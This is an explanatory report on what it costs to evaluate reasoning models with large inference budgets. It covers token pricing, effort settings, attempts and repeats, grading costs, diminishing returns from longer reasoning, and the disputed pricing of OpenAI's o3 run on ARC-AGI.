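# The compute and dollar cost of evaluating reasoning models with large inference budgets

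## What an evaluation run is and how its bill adds up

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do. A tester gives the model a set of tasks and scores its outputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many testers run on many models so they can compare the scores. AI companies publish benchmark results when they release a model, and government institutes, academics and customers run their own tests so they don't have to rely on the company's results.

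Every answer a language model gives takes computation, which costs money. The cost was small when models read a short question and wrote a short reply. Reasoning models cost more to run because their developers train them to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They often score higher when they have room for a longer chain, so one model can get different scores at different prices, and the tester has to choose how much computation to pay for.

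Evaluation runs are billed by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. Companies that sell access to a model usually quote prices per million tokens, and they charge more for the tokens the model writes (output) than for those it reads (input).

### The parts of a run

*Inspect*, a free software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, divides an evaluation into a dataset of tasks, a solver that produces an answer to each task, and a scorer that grades the answers. Its documentation includes two very different examples. In SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the solver sends each question to the model once. Grading is a good part of the work, because it takes a second call to a model, by default the same one, to compare the reply with a reference answer.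 In the other example, a security exercise, the model searches an isolated computer system for a secret string of text, running one command at a time and reading the output until it submits a string. Grading is almost none of the work here, because a simple text match marks the string right or wrong.

An agent is a model that works over many steps, calling tools and reading their results. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, prompts and memory and determines when a run ends. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the scaffold moves GPT-5's score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) treats an agent test as a measurement of a model, a scaffold and a token budget together, because a small change to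 the scaffold can also multiply the cost of the same tasks.

### Three ways to spend more computation

Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than to train it. A tester can increase it by letting the model reason longer, make more attempts or take more agent steps.

The longer a model reasons, the more reasoning tokens it produces, which are the tokens in its intermediate chain. OpenAI does not show this text to customers but reports the number of tokens and bills them as output. A sample response in OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens, so the customer would pay for about seven times as many tokens as the visible answer contains. A question can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If the model reaches the tester's token limit while it is still reasoning, the tester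 pays for the tokens but gets no answer.

Testers control the length of reasoning mostly through the effort setting, which offers labels chosen by the developer, such as low, high and max. These labels do not correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning*, a page on how Inspect translates the labels for each developer, equates "high" with 16,000 reasoning tokens on some older Claude models, while the newest Claude models no longer accept a number of tokens. GPT-6 Astra defaults to medium, Claude Opus 5 to high and GLM-5.3 to max, so a comparison "at default settings" compares models at different effort levels. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the setting is a ceiling, and the model may do no reasoning on a question that looks easy. In practice, testers find out how many tokens an effort setting uses by running the test and counting them.

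An attempt is one complete try at a task. A system may make many attempts and submit a single answer, as in OpenAI's runs of its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Choosing that answer can add to the cost. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods and includes every model call in the cost, even the calls that choose among candidates. A majority vote over the final answers uses no further tokens, while a model that reads all the candidates and selects one can use as many as another attempt would.

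An agent that runs for more steps has time to check its work or recover from a mistake. Giving it extra attempts is harder, because its actions change its surroundings and the system cannot always start over after a bad attempt. Yang and colleagues therefore had their agents draft several plans and carry out only one.

Attempts are easy to confuse with repeats. A repeat is a fresh run of the whole system on the same task that a tester makes to measure how much the result varies. If a system makes eight attempts and submits one answer, one more repeat means eight more attempts. Inconsistent terms add to the confusion, since Inspect calls repeats "epochs" and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls every attempt a "trial".

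The same runs can also yield very different scores, depending on how they are combined. If a model solves a task 75% of the time, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. Meridian Labs, which develops Inspect together with the institute, documents a test that averages its repeats by default but has an option to keep the highest score instead. That option treats five repeats as five attempts from which a perfect judge picks the best, which raises the score even though the model is no better.

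Finally, the token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one task. It covers both input and output tokens unless a source specifies otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* describes three ways to count: all tokens (the default in Inspect), output tokens only, or a weighted mix, such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output. An agent that has read 450,000 tokens and written 50,000 has used all of a 500,000-token budget under the default, 10% of it under an output-only limit, and 19% (95,000 tokens) under the weighted mix. An agent that hits its limit stops, and the scorer grades whatever it has produced so far, nearly always as a failure. Many runs finish before they reach the limit, so Yang and colleagues report the tokens and dollars each method actually used alongside its budget.

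### The cost formula

These pieces fit into one formula:

**cost = tasks × repeats × attempts × (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) + tool and machine time + grading**

The expression in parentheses is the average price of an attempt. Output tokens include reasoning tokens. Cached tokens are text that the model has already processed and must read again. Developers charge a fraction of the input price for them (5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5). The input term covers only uncached text, so testers who work from OpenAI's usage reports need to subtract the cached tokens, which OpenAI includes in its input figure, according to a post on its developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. If a model chooses among the attempts, its tokens should also be included in the bill.

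Tool and machine time covers whatever the model uses besides tokens. In a 2025 price list, Anthropic charged $10 per thousand web searches and, beyond a free allowance, $0.05 an hour for each container, the isolated environment in which a model runs code. At that price, an agent that makes 20 searches per attempt adds 20 cents to the cost of each attempt. When a test requires the agent to train models, renting graphics processors can be a large part of the bill.

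The cost of grading depends on the grader. Anthropic divides graders into code, models and people. Code is cheap, a model costs more, and human experts are slow and expensive. Estimates of what a grading model adds vary widely. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project to pool evaluation results, assumes that grading adds 60% to the tokens of a test. But it also assumes answers of about 20 tokens, and the percentage should be much lower when a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens and the grader reads only the final answer. Token counts are also a poor guide to what grading costs. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), the grader handled nearly half of all the tokens but accounted for less than 3% of the bill. Most of the tokens it handled were input, which had a low price.

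The last two terms are outside the multiplication only because their units differ, and they also grow with the number of runs. Four repeats take four times as much machine time and produce four times as many answers to grade.

The formula also assumes that no calls fail and no work is repeated, but real runs often involve both. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, excludes failed and retried calls from its token count and describes its totals as lower bounds. The totals also exclude debugging, discarded trial runs and an early round of grading with a more expensive set of judges. A tester who budgets from published totals will probably spend more than planned.

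### A worked example

If a model writes 10,000 output tokens on each of a benchmark's 200 questions, one pass produces 2 million tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, the price Yang and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, that pass costs $40, not counting input, tools and grading.

Now suppose the system makes eight attempts at each question, and the tester repeats the whole test four times to see how stable the score is.

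| Design | Attempts in total | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 attempt, 1 repeat | 200 | 2 million | $40 |
| 8 attempts, 1 repeat | 1,600 | 16 million | $320 |
| 8 attempts, 4 repeats | 6,400 | 64 million | $1,280 |

None of these choices is extravagant by itself, but together they make the bill 32 times larger because the factors multiply. An effort setting that triples the reasoning to 30,000 tokens raises the cost to $3,840, and testing five such models raises it to $19,200. Savings multiply too, so a discount on the token price or a smaller set of questions cuts the bill by the same proportion on a large test as on a small one.

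The cost of input can safely be left out here. At $4 per million tokens, a 500-token question costs 0.2 cents to read, compared with 20 cents for the answer. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) ran 20 models many times on competition mathematics, and prompts made up only 1.2% of the tokens. Leaving out input would be a mistake for an agent, which rereads its own growing record at each step.

### Tokens, list price and the developer's cost

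Reports on the cost of evaluation mix up the number of tokens a run used, the list price an outsider pays for them, and what the computation costs the company running the model. A change in one does not necessarily change the others.

Token counts are only a rough measure of the amount of text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic divide text into tokens differently, so the same prompt has a different token count at each company. The amount of computation per token also varies, because a large model does more arithmetic for each token than a small one of the same design.

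The same number of tokens can cost different amounts, depending on the price per token. Anthropic has offered a 50% discount on input and output tokens to customers who submit requests in bulk and wait for the results. The Chinese developer DeepSeek charges about half as much at off-peak hours as at peak hours. Yang and colleagues price DeepSeek's model at the peak rate and warn that their dollar figures are "not invoices". With a 50% bulk discount, the $1,280 test above would cost $640 for the same 64 million tokens.

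A developer's own cost of running a model depends on the chips, the electricity and how many customers' requests the chips can process at once. The list price may also include profit and a contribution to the cost of training, or the company may sell below cost to win customers. Outsiders cannot work back from the price to the cost without knowing these details, which companies have commercial reasons to keep private. The difference matters when a developer publishes scores for its own model, because it ran the test at its own cost, while anyone who wants to check the result pays the list price. If a model's weights are public, however, testers can run it on machines they control and measure the computation directly. *Don't Pass@k* reports hours of processor time alongside its token counts.

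A tester who buys access usually sees the price and the token counts, which come in a usage report with each response. These counts can be incomplete. *GIM* could compute exact totals only for its GPT and Gemini runs, because those companies report input, reasoning and final-answer tokens separately. Someone reading another group's results may have only a dollar figure, which isn't enough to work out the number of tokens. At the prices in the example, $40 buys 2 million output tokens, 4 million output tokens at the bulk discount, or 10 million input tokens.

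## The cost of long reasoning on each question

Longer reasoning makes a benchmark cost more to run even if the questions and the number of attempts stay the same. Some early public figures came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on models from many developers. In April 2025 it disclosed its spending on seven popular benchmarks covering specialised knowledge, mathematics and programming. Testing OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $2,767, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Testing OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning chain, cost $109.

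The o1 run cost about 25 times as much as the GPT-4o run, and length was the larger factor. o1 produced more than 44 million tokens, about 8 times GPT-4o's 5.5 million. Dividing each bill by its tokens gives about $63 per million for o1, just over 3 times GPT-4o's $20. At GPT-4o's average cost per token, the o1 run would have cost about $870, compared with $109 for GPT-4o.

These averages include the cost of input, so the factor of 3 is not exactly the ratio of the two list prices. Input added little to o1's bill, though. Artificial Analysis' *o1* lists OpenAI's price as $60 per million output tokens, so the model's 44 million output tokens cost $2,640, or 95% of the total.

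Some reasoning models cost less to evaluate. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini cost $141, only slightly more than GPT-4o, and o3-mini cost $345 at high effort. Even so, Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 evaluating 12 reasoning models, or about $430 each, and around $2,400 evaluating more than 80 models without reasoning, or less than $30 each.

By late 2025 the model that wrote the most was no longer necessarily the most expensive to test. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, also from DeepLearning.AI, gives the cost of a later and different set of Artificial Analysis benchmarks for three models:

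| Model | Tokens | Cost of the run | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 million | $1,498 | $31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 92 million | $1,201 | $13 |
| GPT-5.1, high | 81 million | $859 | $11 |

Opus 4.5 wrote about half as much as Gemini 3 Pro and still cost more, because Anthropic charged more per token.

### One model at five effort settings

Running one model at several effort settings mostly separates the effect of reasoning length from differences in price and ability between models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* has results for all five settings of an OpenAI model released in September 2026 and since superseded by GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores are from the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. The last column gives the cost of the output tokens at OpenAI's price of $50 per million.

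| Effort setting | Score | Output tokens | Minutes per task | Cost of output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | $515 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | $910 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | $1,280 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | $1,615 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | $2,715 |

Raising the reasoning setting from low to medium adds nine points for $395 of extra output, or about $44 a point. Going from high to xhigh costs another $335 and doesn't change the rounded score. Going from xhigh to max adds two points for $1,100, or $550 a point, and doubles the time per task.

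Output tokens account for only part of the cost. Artificial Analysis puts the full cost per task at $1.42 on low effort and $6.24 on max, a 4.4-fold increase, while output tokens grew 5.3-fold. At max effort the model also processed 1.68 billion input tokens, about 31 for every output token. OpenAI discounts cached input by 90%, so at list prices the input would cost about $1,700 if all of it were cached and $16,800 if none were. The whole run, including output, therefore costs at least $4,400 before any charge for tools or grading. Much of the input probably comes from agent tasks, which now make up a large part of the index. One benchmark in the index allows an agent up to 500 turns per task.

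### Why old and new figures don't line up

Comparing o1's $2,767 with the cost of a 2026 model does not show a reliable trend, because the two runs used different tests. Artificial Analysis has also continued to change the index within 2026.

A model's score and cost per task can change with the version of Artificial Analysis' index. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 at max effort and cost $3.26 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). On the later version 5.0.1 it scored 57 and cost $6.24 per task, although OpenAI's token prices were the same. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 61 in July 2026, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), to 51 in September on version 4.3. That version introduced a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and replaced a banking test with one of business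 workflows that span several applications.

The ratio of max-effort cost to low-effort cost changed less between versions than the dollar amounts did. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and 4 times as much at max effort. On version 5.0.1, max effort cost 4.4 times as much as low effort.

The definition of "cost per task" has also changed. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, it divided the total cost of a run by the number of tasks. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* instead weights each benchmark by its share of the index. This makes a large difference because a set of 3,000 knowledge questions and a set of 91 long office tasks each count for 15% of the score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Multiplying GPT-6 Astra's $6.24 per task by the roughly 5,200 questions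 in the index would give about $32,000, well above what the model's tokens could cost at list price even with no caching.

A published cost can also change without a new run, because Artificial Analysis combines the token counts that developers report with current measurements of how often a model's input comes from the cache.

Comparisons within one version are safer, and they show that the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a test. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at max effort, but Fable used 78,000 output tokens per task and cost $7.63, while Astra used 27,000 and cost $3.26. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the cost per task rose by only about 60% because Astra used fewer tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, used about 40% more output tokens per task at max effort than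 the previous Sonnet. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), without its launch discount the model would cost more per task than Claude Opus 4.8, which scores higher.

### From no reasoning to some

The index now includes so much agent work that it can't isolate what reasoning adds to a plain question. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested this on ten multiple-choice benchmarks with about 4,300 questions covering medicine, physics, mathematics and other fields. They set the reasoning allowance to zero, 1,024 tokens (low), 8,192 (medium) or 24,576 (high). Each model had a separate 4,096 tokens for its answer, so longer reasoning did not leave less room for it.

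Turning reasoning on made the biggest difference. GPT-5.4 went from 61.2% with no reasoning to 73.9% at medium, a gain of 12.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.1 points from the same change. Raising the allowance eightfold, from low to medium, added much less for most models:

| Model | Gain from low to medium |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0.48 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.02 points |
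| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.10 points |

Preet and colleagues consider differences of less than about two points unreliable at this sample size, so the gains for the two GPT models may be noise. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question and scored 68.11%, the same as with no reasoning, so the money spent on those tokens did not improve its score.

GPT-6 Astra may be another case where a little reasoning doesn't help. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* reports that the model scored 45 points and used 12 million output tokens with reasoning off. At low effort, it scored 43 points and used 10.3 million tokens. If both scores come from the same version of the index, low effort saved some tokens but did not improve the score.

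The gain from the first step also depends on the questions. On mathematics it can be large even for a small model. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning adds 24.1% to the accuracy of the open model Qwen-4B and uses 4.5 times as many tokens.

### Diminishing returns and overthinking

Longer reasoning keeps helping on harder questions for some time after it stops helping on easy ones. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured this on two open models with 32 billion parameters each, which is small by the standards of 2026. The main test was 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The researchers set 32 budgets between 500 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model started to finish before reaching its budget, they added the word "Wait" to make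 it continue. When it reached the budget, they ended the reasoning and made it answer.

| Reasoning tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Raising the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens added 7.3 points to DeepSeek-R1-32B's score, and raising it from 8,000 to 16,000 added 1.1. On a separate set of mathematics problems rated by difficulty, accuracy peaked at around 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. A tester who forces the same length on every question will therefore pay for a lot of reasoning that easy questions don't need.

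Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that long reasoning does harm, which they call overthinking. In one example, the model correctly answered 220 to a counting problem after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had double-checked, concluded that it had counted some cases twice, and changed its answer to 198. They read 80 cases in which a right answer turned into a wrong one and judged that in about two thirds of them the model had explicitly talked itself out of the right answer.

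Longer reasoning clearly turns some right answers into wrong ones, but the evidence that it lowers the overall score is weaker. One AIME problem out of 60 is worth 1.7 points, so DeepSeek-R1-32B's drop of 0.9 points after 12,000 tokens amounts to about half a problem. The paper describes a set-up with a single answer per problem, which can't produce a difference that small. Its counts of changed answers also conflict with its scores. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, it counts 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, which should leave fewer correct answers, but its table shows slightly more.

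The same model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000. The difference is about five questions and could be due to chance.

When answer length was left to the model, 71.9% of answers under 4,000 tokens were correct, compared with 44.7% of those over 12,000. But models tend to write more on hard problems, so long answers would be wrong more often even if the extra reasoning helped. These results support a plateau on AIME at around 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for these two models. They don't establish that accuracy falls afterwards, and they are only weak evidence about larger commercial models that stop on their own.

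There is better evidence that much of a long chain is unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen-4B to keep the parts of its reasoning in which it was relatively confident and to cut back the rest when the chain ran long. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the average response shrank from 6,132 tokens to 2,026, while accuracy barely changed (62.4% before, 62.3% after). A tester would pay about a third as much for output and get almost the same score. The method worked less well on another small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, where it cut tokens by more than half but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

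### Permitted tokens and used tokens

In the AIME experiment, the models had to use their entire reasoning budget. Models that can stop early may use far less. At medium effort in *ReasonLab*, models could use up to 8,192 reasoning tokens per question, but GPT-5.4 used 590 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro used 1,611. The models in this comparison used between 7% and 20% of the limit.

A cost estimate based on the full reasoning allowance would be far too high. For the 4,348 questions that GPT-5.4 answered, the allowance comes to 35.6 million reasoning tokens, or $712 at $20 per million. The model used only about 2.6 million tokens, or $51.

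The token budget increased eightfold from low to medium, but the models used only 342 to 788 more tokens per question. The small gains show that multiple-choice questions rarely led these models to reason for longer, so the scores don't measure the effect of reasoning eight times as long.

A setting of "none" can be just as misleading. When Preet and colleagues requested no reasoning from GPT-5, they found in the token logs that it still reasoned on 18.2% of questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. They left both models out of the comparison between reasoning and no reasoning.

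If the token limit is too low, a model's score mostly reflects the limit. In Zeng and colleagues' results, the large open model Kimi averaged exactly 2,048 tokens per answer on AIME and solved none of the problems, probably because a 2,048-token limit cut off every answer. Several other large models averaged close to 2,048 tokens and also scored very low. The claim that a small trained model can beat Gemini 3.1 Pro applies only under similarly tight limits, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge by specifying "matched reasoning-length budgets".

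Artificial Analysis avoids most of this by giving each reasoning model the largest output its developer allows. Its token counts therefore mostly reflect how much a model writes at a given effort setting. This increases the tester's financial risk, because only the developer's maximum limits the length of an answer.

A reasoning model's score is hard to interpret without the number of tokens the model used. Repeating the test also requires the effort setting and the token limit, but neither can replace a measured count. An average alone can hide answers that hit the limit, so Preet and colleagues record each answer's token count and whether the model finished or ran out of tokens.

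## The cost of many attempts per question: o3 on ARC-AGI

A tester can also have the system try each question many times without changing the length of its reasoning. This multiplies the cost by the number of attempts, but the effect on the score is harder to predict because the system can submit only one answer. A correct attempt doesn't raise the score if the system submits a different answer.

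### Choosing one answer

A majority vote over the final answers works when a program can check whether two answers are the same, as with numbers. The vote selects the answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. The majority of three attempts is then right 64.8% of the time, and the majority of a thousand is right almost every time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, three attempts lower its score to 35.2%, and a thousand lower it almost to zero. Real mistakes tend to differ, so a right answer can often win with less than half of the votes.

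Programming problems often come with a few public examples of inputs and their correct outputs. The system can run every candidate program on these examples and keep the one that passes the most. This takes machine time but no tokens. The method fails when the chosen program passes the examples but not the hidden tests that determine the score.

A model can also judge the candidates by reading them all and picking the best. This can work for answers that are hard to compare or run, such as essays, but the tester pays for the judge's tokens, and the judge may pick a wrong answer or fail to pick one.

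Whatever the method, the system's chance of success is a product:

**chance of a correct submission = chance that at least one attempt is correct × chance of picking a correct attempt when there is one**

Adding attempts never lowers the first factor, pass@k, but it can lower the chance of picking a correct answer, because there are more wrong answers to choose from.

### Selection with every call charged

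Yang and colleagues measured both parts of this product with SELF-POT, a benchmark of 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and agent work. They ran five low-priced reasoning models on it and counted every call toward each model's cost.

With one attempt at each of the 100 programming tasks, the five models solved a combined 419 out of 500. With two attempts, using the public examples to choose between them, they solved 450, an average gain of 6.2 percentage points. No model failed a task with two attempts that it had solved with one. The extra attempts cost about $20 in total, or roughly 66 cents for each additional task solved.

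When each model wrote three programs and then judged which one to submit, the models solved 376 tasks, scoring 8.6 points lower than with a single attempt. At least one of the three programs was correct for 457 tasks. If a model returned no valid choice, the system submitted nothing and the model failed the task. GLM-5 wrote a correct program for 88 of the 100 tasks but submitted a correct one for only 55. In 27 of the other 33, it made no valid choice.

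Yang and colleagues then applied other rules to the same saved programs:

| Rule for choosing among the same three programs | Solved, of 500 | Change from one attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge, with no submission if it fails to choose | 376 | −8.6 points |
| Judge, with the first program as a fallback | 437 | +3.6 points |
| Most public examples passed | 453 | +6.8 points |
| Perfect selection | 457 | +7.6 points |

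The fallback rule recovered 61 tasks at no extra cost, so most of the original loss came from how the system handled a failed judgment. A tester who saw only the score of 376 could wrongly conclude that extra attempts hurt. Under the best rule, which checks programs against the examples, adding a third program raised the number of solved tasks only from 450 to 453.

The judge was also expensive. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one attempt cost 1.3 cents per task, two attempts cost 2.7 cents, and three attempts with a judge cost 7.7 cents. Three attempts alone would have cost about 4 cents, so the judge accounted for nearly half of the total. Across the five models, replacing the judge with the public examples cut costs by between 12% and 49%.

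The judge did better on mathematics problems, which have no examples to check answers against. Three attempts with a judge raised the average score by 4.0 points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7). But a majority vote over the same answers did almost as well. It was right on 182 of 292 sets of answers, and the judge, with the fallback rule, was right on 186. That difference could easily be chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less.

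Using a stronger model once can cost less than running a weaker one several times. With three attempts and a judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 of the 60 mathematics problems for 17.6 cents each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt for 10.3 cents each. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, Flash would cost 8.8 cents, less than Opus.

The system can also use the extra calls to criticise and rewrite a single answer. If a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, repairs a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of its right ones, its score changes by (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *d*. A model that is right 80% of the time, repairs 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 3% of its right ones gains 2 points from repairs but loses 2.4 from spoiled answers, a net loss of 0.4. With *d* unchanged, a more accurate model loses more points to spoiled answers. In SELF-POT, the two models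 that could run this method gained an average of 0.8 points in mathematics and lost 0.5 in programming, both within the range of chance.

None of the methods raised the average score on agent tasks. Drafting several plans and carrying out one lowered scores by more than 4 points on office-style work in apps. But many of these runs broke down before the agent acted (159 of 160 for MiniMax M2.5), so they are weak evidence about whether comparing plans helps.

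### Six attempts and 1,024 attempts

SELF-POT stopped at three attempts per task. The best-known test with a very large number of attempts is OpenAI's December 2024 run of a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles that are easy for people but were hard for AI models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's models had scored 0% in 2020 and only 5% in 2024, with GPT-4o.

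ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested o3 on 400 public tasks and 100 "semi-private" ones, which it does not publish but has to send to a company's servers during a test. OpenAI chose the two settings, 6 attempts per task and 1,024. The current version of ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists these results:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Score | Tokens | Cost of the run | Cost per task |
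|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 |

On the semi-private tasks, o3 used about 55,000 tokens per attempt in both settings. The larger run had 171 times as many attempts and cost 170 times as much, so nearly all of the extra cost came from the additional attempts. Most of the attempts must have run in parallel, because the time per task rose only from 1.3 minutes to 13.8.

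The larger run solved about 12 more tasks for an extra $453,000, or about $38,000 for each additional task. Its average cost per solved task was much lower, about $5,200, because six attempts were already enough to solve most of those tasks. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per task to solve the same kind of puzzle.

Toby Ord (2025) calculated that each o3 attempt produced about 137 pages of text. The 1,024 attempts at one puzzle total about 43 million words, close to the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He added that his ten-year-old could solve these puzzles in about four minutes.

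The comparison is less clean on the public tasks, where o3 used about 46,000 tokens per attempt in the smaller run and 23,000 in the larger one. ARC Prize does not explain this difference. The number of attempts still rose 171-fold, so total tokens rose only 86-fold.

The results also don't show how many attempts were worth paying for. ARC Prize tested nothing between 6 and 1,024 attempts, so 50 might have produced most of the gain at a twentieth of the cost. How o3 turned its attempts into an answer is also not public. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and created the benchmark, guessed that another model evaluated the chains of reasoning. He pointed out that a chain written in ordinary language can't be run on the examples as a program can. If he was right, o3 depended on the kind of selection that failed most often in SELF-POT's programming tests, and its 1,024 attempts at some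 of the puzzles it missed may have included a correct answer.

### Why the same run has had several prices

Published cost figures for the 1,024-attempt run range from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task, all based on the same token count. OpenAI had not set a public price for o3, so ARC Prize used the prices of other models and twice changed which prices it used.

The first version of the results gave a cost only for the smaller runs. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded it as $6,677 for the 400 public tasks. That works out to $60 per million tokens, the same as the output price of OpenAI's earlier o1 model. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher. In December 2025 it switched again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. Multiplying the semi-private token counts by each price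 gives:

| Price used | Per million tokens | Per task, 6 attempts | Per task, 1,024 attempts | Whole run, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o1, December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 | $342,000 |
| o1-pro, March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 | $3.42 million |
| o3-pro, December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 | $456,000 |

Ord's April 2025 figures of $3,000 and $30,000 are rounded versions of the first two prices. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next benchmark in the series, gives another estimate, $20,000 per task, which doesn't match the token count at any of the three prices.

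ARC Prize seems to have left one row of its table out of the last update. The $66,772 listed for six attempts at the public tasks is about $600 per million tokens, the old o1-pro price. At $80 per million, the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per task instead of $167. In the table as printed, the larger public run made 171 times as many attempts for only 11 times the cost. With the corrected figure, it cost about 86 times as much, in line with its token use, and each additional public task it solved cost about $21,600.

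Estimates that start from the number of attempts can also be wrong. Willison estimated that the larger public run cost $1.15 million by multiplying $6,677 by 172, ARC Prize's figure for the difference in compute. But the run used only 86 times as many tokens, so it would have cost about $570,000 at the price he used.

The choice of price also affected how people judged the model. When ARC Prize adopted the o1-pro price, Ord argued that o3 was barely above the trend set by the o1 models, since it now appeared to cost ten times as much for the same score. The $80 estimate is only a third higher than the original, so the cost figures no longer support his argument. His other reason for doubt still holds. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, and ARC Prize could not test a version without that training.

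OpenAI never sold the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested, so no later price can show what the run cost. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the released version was a different one. The $456,000 is what an outsider would have paid for the run's 5.7 billion tokens at o3-pro's price. What OpenAI spent on its own chips is unknown. The token count is a more dependable measure of the run's size, and readers can multiply it by whatever price seems most suitable.

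### ARC Prize's cost rules

Before it tested o3, ARC Prize had already set a $10,000 limit on the cost of running a submission in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. It offered to reimburse up to $2,500 of the cost of a new high score. Participants had to cover the rest, which gave them a reason to make their systems cheaper.

Under this rule, o3's score of 75.7% with six attempts qualified for first place on the public leaderboard, but its score of 87.5% did not qualify. At the o1-pro price, however, the six-attempt run would have cost $20,100 and exceeded the limit.

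After the o3 test, ARC Prize began requiring every reported result to include efficiency, and provisionally chose cost as the measure. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and, according to its notes, includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

ARC Prize's current testing policy keeps the $10,000 limit for each semi-private run. Costs are calculated from public list prices, regardless of the developer's own costs. ARC Prize often tests a model at several effort settings but runs each only once, so its scores include no measure of variation between runs. Independent submissions have the same spending limit and must finish within 12 hours. Developers can spend any amount on training a model before the test.

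### Costs on ARC-AGI-2

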